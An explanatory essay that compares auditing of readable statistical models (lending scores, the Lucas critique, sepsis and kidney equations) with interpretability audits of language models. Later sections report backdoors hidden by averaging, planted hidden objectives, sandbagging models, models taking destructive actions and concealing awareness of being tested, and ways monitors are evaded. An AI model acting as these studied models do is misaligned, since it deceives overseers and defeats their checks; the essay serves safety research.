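Opposite errors can cancel in a circuit's faithfulness score too. Suppose the full network's logit for the right answer is 3 higher than its logit for the wrong answer on each of two prompts. In a proposed circuit, the right answer's logit is 7 higher on the first prompt and 1 lower on the second. The circuit's average difference is (7 − 1)/2 = 3, the same as the network's, so it scores 100% on a common measure of faithfulness even though it gives the wrong answer on the second prompt. Haklay and colleagues therefore also report how often the circuit and the network output the same token, which would be 50% here.

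The score is also sensitive to small changes in the ablation method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, conclude that published scores partly reflect researchers' choices, because the method determines what task the circuit has to perform. A circuit that scores 90% in one paper may not be better than one that scores 70% in another.

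Researchers testing a circuit also choose which connections to leave intact. A component may send its output to 50 later components, while the proposed circuit includes only one of those connections. Many researchers keep all 50 during the test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a stricter test that keeps only the connections in the circuit. Keeping the extra connections raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. When the difference is that large, most of the circuit's apparent success comes from connections outside it.

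### Circuits that differ between prompts

If different prompts use different mechanisms, a circuit found from their average may describe none of them well. There is some evidence for this in work that Makou and colleagues cite. Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the task about two people and found that the circuits fell into families. In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso showed that the standard circuit for that task fails systematically on some harmless inputs.

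But finding different circuits doesn't prove that the network works differently. Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task, in which a model reads a sequence such as "A B C D", later reads "A B C" again, and has to produce "D". They built four sets of prompts from words of different frequencies, ranging from rare to common, and a fifth, mixed set. They then searched for a circuit three times with each set in each of five models, which produced 75 circuits.

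The circuits for rare and common words looked different, and those for rare words were larger. But connections found in only one set's circuit also improved performance on the other sets. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most sets achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that the search had picked different but interchangeable parts of the same mechanism. To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. The method found two distinct mechanisms in those networks.

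This is good evidence against large differences between rare and common words on one simple task. But the smallest difference in accuracy that the test could reliably detect was between 0.013 and 0.026, depending on the model. The test could therefore miss a mechanism that affected fewer than one prompt in 100, and those prompts may be the ones that matter for safety.

### How a rare harmful case disappears

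Suppose an auditor measures a component's effect on the log-odds of a harmful answer over 10,000 prompts. Ten of the prompts contain the secret phrase that triggers a backdoor. The component raises the log-odds by 6 on these ten, enough to turn a probability of 0.7% into 73%, and lowers the log-odds by 0.01 on the other 9,990. The average effect is (10 × 6 − 9,990 × 0.01)/10,000, or about −0.004, so the component looks slightly protective.

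Averaging the absolute values of the effects prevents cancellation, but the dangerous component's average is still only about 0.016. A harmless component that changes the log-odds by 0.1 on every prompt would rank far above it. A circuit without the dangerous component could also match the full network's answer on 99.9% of prompts while missing every case of the backdoor.

The auditor, who has access to the network, can find the component by measuring its effect on each prompt separately, instead of averaging, and then reading the prompts where the effect is largest. Economists can't do this because they estimate effects by comparing groups.

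Checking the largest effect in a sample of prompts can reveal a backdoor only if the sample contains the trigger. If the trigger appears in one of every 1,000 prompts, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of missing it. The largest effect in that sample could then be a harmless 0.01, so an auditor who suspects a backdoor has to search for prompts that might trigger it.

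## Whether the reading survives a change of conditions

A coefficient that describes a lender's past borrowers well may not describe future ones, either because the new borrowers differ or because they change their behavior in response to the score.

Suppose 1,000 past borrowers had a low debt ratio and 100 of them defaulted, while another 1,000 had a high ratio and 200 defaulted. The odds of default were 2.25 times as high in the high-ratio group, which gives a coefficient of 0.81. The lender then publishes its formula. The next 2,000 borrowers are just like the first, except that half of those with a high ratio lower it by getting a higher credit limit. If this doesn't change their risk of default, the low-ratio group now has 1,500 people and 200 defaults, and the high-ratio group has 500 people and 100 defaults. The coefficient falls to 0.49. The original estimate was correct for the first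 borrowers but is wrong for the new ones, partly because the lender published it.

### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that economic policy has this effect on economic models. Governments at the time compared policies with large sets of regression equations, which had the general form:

next period's economy = F(this period's economy, policy, θ, chance)

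Here θ stands for all the coefficients. Economists estimated θ from past data, then put a different policy into the formula without changing θ. Lucas objected that θ summarises the decisions of households and firms, which depend partly on what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes their expectations, and therefore their decisions and θ. He proposed replacing θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the rule the government follows.

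One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Firms invest somewhat more if they expect the credit to last, and if they expect it to end soon, they also have a reason to buy now rather than later. Lucas calculated that switching on a credit that typically lasts one year and then disappears for five could raise investment about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit of the same size. He thought the true ratio was probably somewhat smaller, because firms take time to adjust, but a coefficient estimated under one kind of credit would still be badly wrong for the other.

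### Inflation and unemployment

The best-known case is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. A simple version with invented numbers is:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose people have long expected inflation of 2%, while actual inflation has varied between 1% and 3%. An analyst who regresses unemployment on inflation will find that unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation. The formula seems to imply that 6% inflation would cut unemployment to 3%. If the government raises inflation to 6%, unemployment falls to 3% at first. Once people expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 5%, while inflation stays at 6%. The constant in the formula has risen from 6 to 8.

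In Lucas's own model the slope can change too. Sellers who can raise their prices don't know whether demand for their own goods has risen or all prices are going up. They produce more only to the extent that they believe the first explanation, and the share of a surprise that they attribute to their own market is:

τ² / (σ² + τ²)

where τ² measures how much prices vary between markets and σ² measures how unpredictable the general price level is. If the two are equal, the share is 1/2. If erratic policy makes σ² four times as large, the share falls to 1/5, and output responds less than half as strongly to the same surprise.

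Bryan's *The Great Inflation* recounts that American policymakers in the 1960s believed they could permanently lower unemployment by accepting modestly higher inflation. The economists Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman warned that people would learn to expect the inflation. In 1964 inflation was about 1% and unemployment was 5%. Ten years later inflation was over 12% and unemployment was above 7%. According to the San Francisco Fed (2008), data from the 1960s clearly supported a Phillips curve, but data from the next two decades showed no smooth long-run relationship between inflation and unemployment, although a short-run trade-off remained possible.

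The 1970s are not a clean test of Lucas's argument, because the price of crude oil quadrupled after the 1973 embargo, which raised both prices and unemployment. Later research gives better evidence that expectations mattered. *The Slope of the Phillips Curve* (Hazell, Herreño and colleagues, 2021) begins with a standard regression that assumes people expect last year's inflation to continue. Between 1960 and 1983, inflation fell over the year by 0.67 points for each point of unemployment above its normal level, but between 2000 and 2019 it fell by only 0.03 points.

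They then compared American states, which cancels out beliefs about the central bank's long-run policy because those beliefs affect every state. Estimated this way, the slope was small even in the 1980s and only halved after 1990. Without this correction, the same data implied a slope 50 to 100 times steeper in the earlier period. Most of the apparent collapse therefore came from changing expectations, as Lucas would have predicted. But the result also suggests that a coefficient can be fairly stable when researchers separate it from expectations.

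### A sepsis score in other hospitals

A risk score can still fail when it is used at a new hospital, even though patients don't change their blood pressure to influence it. In 2018 Epic, a medical records software company, released a score that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. The Epic Sepsis Model is a penalised logistic regression, which has the same form as the lender's formula but is fitted in a way that discourages large coefficients. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

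*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 cases of sepsis, or 67%, and only about one in eight alerts was correct. It identified 183 patients with sepsis to whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

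Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the company replied that the researchers had ignored the tuning hospitals should do first and had used a low threshold for alerts. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. The two sides also defined sepsis differently, which better explains part of the gap. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers accepted Epic's analysis on its own terms but considered its definition, which relied on billing codes, too imprecise to be useful to patients.

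The case shows that a simple formula can perform poorly outside the hospitals where its developers fitted it. It does not show whether disclosing the coefficients would have helped, because outsiders could not inspect them, although Epic told Fierce Healthcare that administrators at its customers' hospitals could see the full formula. An informed reader might have objected that the inputs included the antibiotics a patient had received, because doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss in a later test that used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment.

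*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the model with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. If so, the coefficients would be less informative in the hospitals where warnings are most needed.

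Epic's second version, released in 2022, combines many decision trees and is harder to read than a regression. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one did better at all four.

| Health system | AUC of new version | Score at which it catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
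|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This doesn't show that less readable models transfer better, because Epic had also addressed known faults in the old version and each health system tuned the new one on its own past patients. Even after tuning, the same score meant different things at different health systems. If every system set its threshold to catch 60% of cases, a patient with a score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at the other three.

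### Good rankings and wrong probabilities

A score can rank people correctly and still give them the wrong probabilities, which statisticians call poor calibration. Suppose a recession adds 0.7 to every borrower's log-odds of default. The lender's coefficients for late payments, debt ratio and account age are still right, and the formula ranks borrowers as well as before. But an applicant with a predicted risk of 27% now has a real risk of 43%, and a predicted 10% is really 18%. Only the constant, −3.0, is out of date. Anyone can read it, but nothing in the formula shows that it no longer fits. The proof that the lender will never refuse certain applicants with clean records holds in any population, so the lender will keep accepting them at nearly twice the risk it intended.

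A Dutch sepsis score for family doctors had a similar fault. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* reports how it performed in two sets of hospital patients. Among 440 patients at a teaching hospital in the south of the Netherlands, a simplified version had a good AUC of 0.80, but 163 patients had sepsis, 1.4 times the total of about 116 that it predicted. Among 1,340 patients at an academic hospital in the north, the AUC was 0.70. The two hospitals used different definitions of sepsis, and neither had the kind of patients the score was meant for, so some loss of performance was likely. Even so, a doctor who relied on the predicted probabilities in the first hospital would have underestimated the danger.

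### Probes and features on new inputs

The label that researchers gave a feature after looking at familiar text may no longer fit on a new kind of input, even though the feature is still the same direction in the network's activity.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this with Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google. They used logistic regression to train two kinds of probe to detect a concept, an ordinary one on the model's activations and another on a small number of sparse autoencoder features, which are easier to read because many have labels. For eight concepts, they then tested the probes on 300 examples that differed from the training data. They translated the text for three concepts, altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters for three others, and used extreme versions of grammar and logic tests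 for the last two. The probes built from features often did worse than the ordinary ones.

The researchers wondered whether the probes had relied on irrelevant features. For three concepts where the feature probes had done badly, they asked another language model to rank eight features by relevance and dropped the least relevant. This raised the AUC on the new examples by 0.024 for one concept and 0.052 for another, much less than the AUC the probes had lost.

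The larger problem was that relevant features did not carry over to new conditions. One feature, labelled "mentions of living rooms", identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. A more accurate label would have mentioned English. If a feature labelled "requests for weapons" had the same limitation, a monitor built on it could miss the same request in French, and an auditor who tested the feature only in English would not know.

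The ordinary probe's advantage is a problem for the argument from readable parameters, because the probe with named parts was less reliable. But the test covered only eight concepts, and none of them was deception or harmful intent. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a study by Gallifant and others in which feature probes beat ordinary ones on safety-related data, but they point out that the feature probes could use every token in a text while the ordinary ones could use only one. In their own experiments, letting feature probes use every token raised the share of datasets on which they beat ordinary probes from 2.2% to 19.6%. Giving ordinary probes a similar advantage cut that share to 8.7%.

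Probes have also had some success with deliberately hidden behaviour. Kantamneni and colleagues mention that in 2024 MacDiarmid and others used probes to catch "sleeper agents", models in which researchers had planted a backdoor. But a model that learned to deceive people in some other way might represent deception differently.

### Evidence that some readings transfer

Some features hold up better than probes trained for the purpose. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that responds to ungrammatical text and compared it with the labels in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In many of the cases where they disagreed, the label seemed to be wrong. A majority vote of three language models contradicted 25% of the dataset's labels. On those sentences, the single feature was more accurate than a probe built from 128 features, which was much more accurate than an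 ordinary probe. Unlike the probes, the autoencoder was trained without the faulty labels. The language models may also have made mistakes, since native speakers had earlier disagreed with only 13% of the labels.

The evidence on circuits is also mixed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Li and others in which circuits often failed to generalise, and traces such failures to non-identifiability. Joshi and colleagues also describe circuits as brittle when inputs change, but the study they cite, by Miller and colleagues, mainly varied the ablation method. In contrast, Makou and colleagues' circuits for rare and common words were interchangeable, and Gao and colleagues' prediction about long lists also held in ordinary models.

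As with the stable slope of the Phillips curve, researchers in these cases had identified something that the change of conditions didn't affect. Joshi and colleagues compare identifying such things to telling a magnetised iron filing from an ordinary one. The two look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Likewise, researchers can't tell from English text alone whether a feature represents a living room or the English words for it.

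### After further training

Developers also keep training their models, which changes the models' weights. Suppose a probe reads deception from two neurons with weights of 1 and 0, so it uses only the first. After further training, the model represents deception just as strongly but in the direction (0.6, 0.8), mostly on the second neuron. The old probe now picks up only 60% of the signal, although its weights haven't changed. An auditor could fit a new probe, but would first have to notice that the old one had weakened.

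The closest counterpart to the Lucas critique arises when developers train a model against an interpretability signal. For example, penalising the model whenever a deception probe is active can weaken the probe's signal without removing the deception. People can also adapt to a monitor even when the model stays the same. Someone whose request triggers an alarm can reword the request until it no longer does, much as the borrowers raised their credit limits.

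### Testing again

Wong and colleagues (2026) recommend that every hospital test the sepsis model on its own patients. Economic forecasters did something similar in the 1970s. When an equation's predictions had been too high for several periods, they lowered its constant by the average error. Lucas thought these adjustments explained much of their success, and accepted that his critique was only occasionally important for short-term forecasts. The lender could correct for a recession in the same way, by adding 0.7 to its model's constant.

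The correction works only after the errors have appeared. Lenders may wait years to learn who defaults, and a government that relies on past errors must adopt a new policy to learn what it does. By contrast, developers can run a network on new kinds of input before releasing it. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful requests in English but only 80% in French. In a test of 100 harmful French requests, it would typically catch between 76 and 84, so even this small test would probably reveal the problem. Developers could repeat the test after every round of training, and extend it whenever users find a new way to phrase a harmful request.

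## Whether auditors with full access find the faults

A test reveals a fault only if someone thinks to run it. People who can read a model's parameters might notice faults that nobody thought to test for, as researchers did in a mid-1990s American project on pneumonia.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One of the models, a list of rules, included a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A hospital that followed the rule and sent them home would have taken away the care that had lowered their risk.

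The most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers reasoned that if the rules had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks had too. They knew ways to repair that fault, but not what other faults the networks might have. For example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, if pregnant women received extra care. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could correct the coefficient by hand.

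Caruana and colleagues later fitted a generalised additive model (GAM) to data on 14,199 patients. A GAM gives each input its own curve instead of a single coefficient, and they also included interactions between some pairs of inputs. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843) and still readable. Asthma again appeared to lower risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. The heart-rate curve looked odd, which led the researchers to discover that 91% of patients had a recorded rate of 0. This meant that their heart rate was normal or had not been measured.

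This is good evidence that readable models can expose dangerous faults, including faults that an opaque model fitted to the same data would share. But the asthma fault was unusually easy to recognise, because the coefficient's sign contradicted what doctors know. If extra care had also made heart failure look less dangerous than it is, but its coefficient had stayed positive, a reader would have had no obvious reason to question it.

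### A coefficient that everyone could see

Doctors could read a controversial coefficient in kidney medicine for years before American institutions agreed to remove it. Laboratories use the level of creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle, to estimate how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood. Two widely used equations, MDRD and CKD-EPI, gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same creatinine, age and sex. *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI estimated glomerular filtration* puts the increase at 21.2% for MDRD and 15.9% for CKD-EPI.

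An increase of that size could change a diagnosis. Doctors usually class a filtration rate below 60 as at least moderate chronic kidney disease. A Black patient whose estimate was 55 before the CKD-EPI equation's adjustment for race would have an estimate of 55 × 1.159 ≈ 64 after it, and would fall outside that class.

The equations' developers had observed higher creatinine in Black participants. *Promoting Anti-Racism in Clinical Practice* explains that researchers attributed this to greater muscle mass. On that view, the coefficient corrected another input, as the age coefficient did in the blood-pressure score.

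*Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* calculated that if laboratories simply deleted the race coefficient from the CKD-EPI equation, about 981,000 more Black adults would count as having at least moderate kidney disease, raising the share of Black adults in that category from 5.8% to 10.4%. The equation alone can't show how many of them have kidney disease that doctors had missed and how many have healthy kidneys. Finding out requires measuring filtration directly, by putting a chemical into the blood and tracking how quickly the kidneys clear it.

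Critics argued that the higher estimates could delay referrals to kidney specialists and transplant teams, and lead doctors to prescribe drugs that damage weak kidneys. They also objected that race is a social category, that hospitals applied it inconsistently, and that it was unclear how to classify people of mixed ancestry. However, *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* notes that dropping race without changing the other coefficients underestimates kidney function in Black adults by more. Doctors relying on an estimate that is too low might give a patient too little of a drug.

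Two American kidney organisations set up a task force in 2020. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* reports that it considered 26 approaches over ten months and heard testimony from patients and doctors. In 2021 it recommended a new version of the CKD-EPI equation, which researchers had refitted without race, changing the other coefficients too. The estimated number of Americans with chronic kidney disease fell from 29.6 million to 26.9 million. The new equation lowers estimates of kidney function for Black adults, so it must have raised them for many other people. *Urological impact of race-free estimated glomerular filtration rate equations* reports that the European federation of clinical laboratories opposes the change.

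The CKD-EPI coefficient had been public since 2009, and the one in MDRD for longer. Readability let critics state the exact size of the adjustment and work out whom it affected. But the dispute was over whether the coefficient was a fault, which depended on measurements of kidney function and on a judgement about which patients should bear the remaining errors.

### Experiments on people who read models

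These cases don't show how often readers miss a fault, since nobody writes up the ones that stay hidden. Experimenters can measure the rate by choosing the fault themselves.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with a total of 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Everyone who had a model received the same predictions, but the researchers varied whether the model used two inputs or eight and whether people could see its coefficients.

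In the first experiment, people who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were the best at predicting its output. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input model with its coefficients hidden. They would have done better to follow them, because the model was more accurate than they were.

The experiment also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. People who could see that coefficient corrected the error less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices closer to the national average, gave the same result.

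The coefficients probably distracted people from the apartment itself. The disadvantage disappeared in the third experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, but only for participants who weren't warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

The participants were members of the public pricing apartments in a short online task, so trained auditors might do better. The researchers, who were looking for a weakness in the model, had successfully audited it themselves. They realised from the coefficients that the model would overvalue bathrooms, and they designed the strange apartments around that flaw. They write that this would have been harder with an opaque model.

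Professionals also miss faults, even when a question directs them to the right place. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company examining a model that predicts income from census data. Six used a GAM, the type of model in the pneumonia study. The other five used SHAP, a tool that explains an opaque model by dividing credit for each prediction among the inputs.

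The researchers built six common problems into the exercise and asked a question about each. For instance, they changed the recorded age of 10% of high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age, then asked how age related to income. The data scientists noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. Only four questioned the jump at 38. One data scientist wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, the data scientists rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

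Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. These participants were less confident in the model than the others, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions and rated it about as ready for use. Roughly two thirds of all participants rated the model more ready than not.

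The survey also gives some support to readable models. People using the GAM read their charts more accurately than people using SHAP, and they had less confidence in the model when the charts were nonsense. Both studies show that people overestimate what they have understood. Neither had a group working without a tool, so they don't show that the tools made people worse at finding problems.

### Auditing games

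Researchers have run this kind of experiment on neural networks as a game. One team plants a fault in a model, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is.

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a hidden objective in a language model. They first trained it on invented documents about quirks in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed quirk was giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit many of these quirks and to conceal this when asked about its goals. The model also exploited quirks that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had acquired a general objective and not just a set of habits.

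Four teams investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data, and Amodei cites the exercise as evidence that interpretability tools can help. But the training data included documents that described the quirks in plain English, so the game doesn't show what the teams could have done with the weights alone. The game also involved only four teams and one model. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI agent with similar tools succeeded at the same task 13% of the time.

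*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison. The researchers gave each of 56 language models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using a more effective method for half of each group.

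An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and the researchers measured how much an additional tool helped.

| Additional tool | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
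| Reports from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Writing the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's message | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

The last three tools need no access to the model's internals. They worked well only when a second AI model supplied many varied prompts, because the agent used the tools poorly on its own.

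Tools that used the internals helped most with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. They raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse on average. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall on any type of model, though they sometimes helped with a particular behaviour. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, but two tools that worked without internal access reached 15 in 16.

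Some of the failures resembled those of the data scientists. In a model that faked programming solutions, a sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, where a tool can surface the right evidence without leading the investigator to the right hypothesis.

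A more capable agent or a skilled person might close some of that gap, so these results are better evidence about current tools used by a small model than about what interpretability can achieve. The test may also have been too easy, because the researchers planted each behaviour with brief, narrow training. Earlier work suggests that such training leaves clear traces inside a model, and faults from ordinary training may be more diffuse.

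### False alarms

Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so an agent could not make a false accusation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included models both with and without the fault, so false accusations counted as errors. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test to conceal an ability. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

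A second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying deception probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three innocent models. The probes worked better than the transcripts and correctly identified one of the sandbaggers, but they also responded to the double negatives. This is the same problem as a feature with the wrong label, and the first team had exploited it on purpose.

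In a second round, the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single correct worked example restored a sandbagging model's full performance. But the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. A developer could use this training to remove sandbagging without knowing whether the model had been sandbagging.

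Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and a handful of models can't give a reliable detection rate. Their first team was also trying to defeat the auditors, so the result is most relevant to a malicious developer or a model that actively hides its abilities. Less secretive models are easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the methods Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an AI agent identified all three models the researchers had trained to sabotage the company and cleared two harmless ones, but none of the saboteurs had learned to conceal their sabotage.

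### Internal evidence in release decisions

Developers now use some of these tools on the models they sell, and report the results in a system card, a document that describes a new model's tests and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, included a section on internal analyses. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of that card, the company monitored the model during training with an automated system that tracked sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and awareness of being tested. The system picked out the transcripts where these features were most active, grouped similar ones and filtered them for worrying behaviour. Looking at extremes keeps a rare harmful case from being lost in an average.

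According to the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic reported that its internal analyses indicated the model was aware it was crossing a line. This would be hard to learn from conversation. The company also found that the model did not always say when it was aware of being tested. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised the card, reports that in coding tasks where cheating the grader was easy, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded. Findings like these depend on the internal activity having been labelled correctly. They are still useful, because developers have less reason to trust a model's test results if it behaves well when it detects a test.

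Anthropic's overall claims about safety often rely on model behaviour. In July 2026, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model yet, based on an automated behavioural audit. In September, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of a series of disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, rather than anything found by examining a model's internals.

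In a September 2026 update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI said that observing no failures in tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Transformer, a news site about AI, quotes the card as saying that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". OpenAI says it relies mainly on the model being well aligned and treats monitoring of the model's written reasoning as additional protection. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical review, argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI counted as good news could instead be a warning sign.

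### Whether interpretability could rule out deception

The main reason to still want internal evidence is that a deceptive model may lie when questioned. Amodei writes that trying to detect deception by talking to a model is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists. He would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI.

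Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to hold a similar view. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda accepts that behaviour is an unreliable guide, but argues that people who contrast it with interpretability hold interpretability to a lower standard. Researchers can find evidence of a deceptive circuit, but to show that a model has none, they would have to know they hadn't missed one. It is unclear whether understanding 99% of a model, or even 99.99%, would be enough.

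One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could get around this by running only that part and leaving out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations account for at most 20% to 50% of the small parts of models that they address. Nanda added that even a reconstruction made of labelled features could carry information missing from the labels, for example in the exact strength of each feature. The proposal would work only with a much stricter standard of understanding than today's.

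A different reply supports Amodei. Companies train their products intensively to sound friendly and honest, whereas researchers put much less effort into how their test models converse. A commercial model's statements about itself may therefore be less informative than the auditing games suggest, and its internal activity more informative by comparison. AuditBench gives this argument only limited support, because stronger training against confessing made the models harder to audit but also removed the benefit of the internal tools.

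Amodei and Nanda disagree less than it first appears, because Amodei's goal for 2027 is to detect most problems, while Nanda doubts that any method can reach something like 99.9% reliability against a system much more intelligent than people. Nanda still wants interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards, and told 80,000 Hours that probes are simple and boring but "actually work". *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, December 2025) describes how the DeepMind team gave up trying to reverse-engineer models completely and now chooses projects that it can test on practical safety tasks.

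Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have a hidden fault. An audit finds each fault 58% of the time, the rate for the best tool in AuditBench, and never flags a sound model. It catches 116 faulty models and passes the other 84 along with the 800 sound ones. A model that passes therefore has a 9.5% chance of being faulty, down from 20%. For the hardest group of models in AuditBench, the average success rate was 22%. At that rate, a model that passes still has a 16% chance of being faulty. Repeating the audit helps less if the same tools keep missing the same faults.

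Deliberate sabotage is even harder to find. Theoretical work shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a fault in certain kinds of model that no feasible computation will detect, even with access to every parameter.

An auditor who finds a fault can usually prove it by supplying an input that triggers it. To prove there is no fault, the auditor has to define the fault exactly and account for every input, as the lender can for applicants with clean records. People may not agree on the definition even when the model is a single line of arithmetic, as with the kidney equation. Deception in a language model has no agreed formal definition, and no method of proof works on a model that large. Compact proofs have succeeded only on very small networks.
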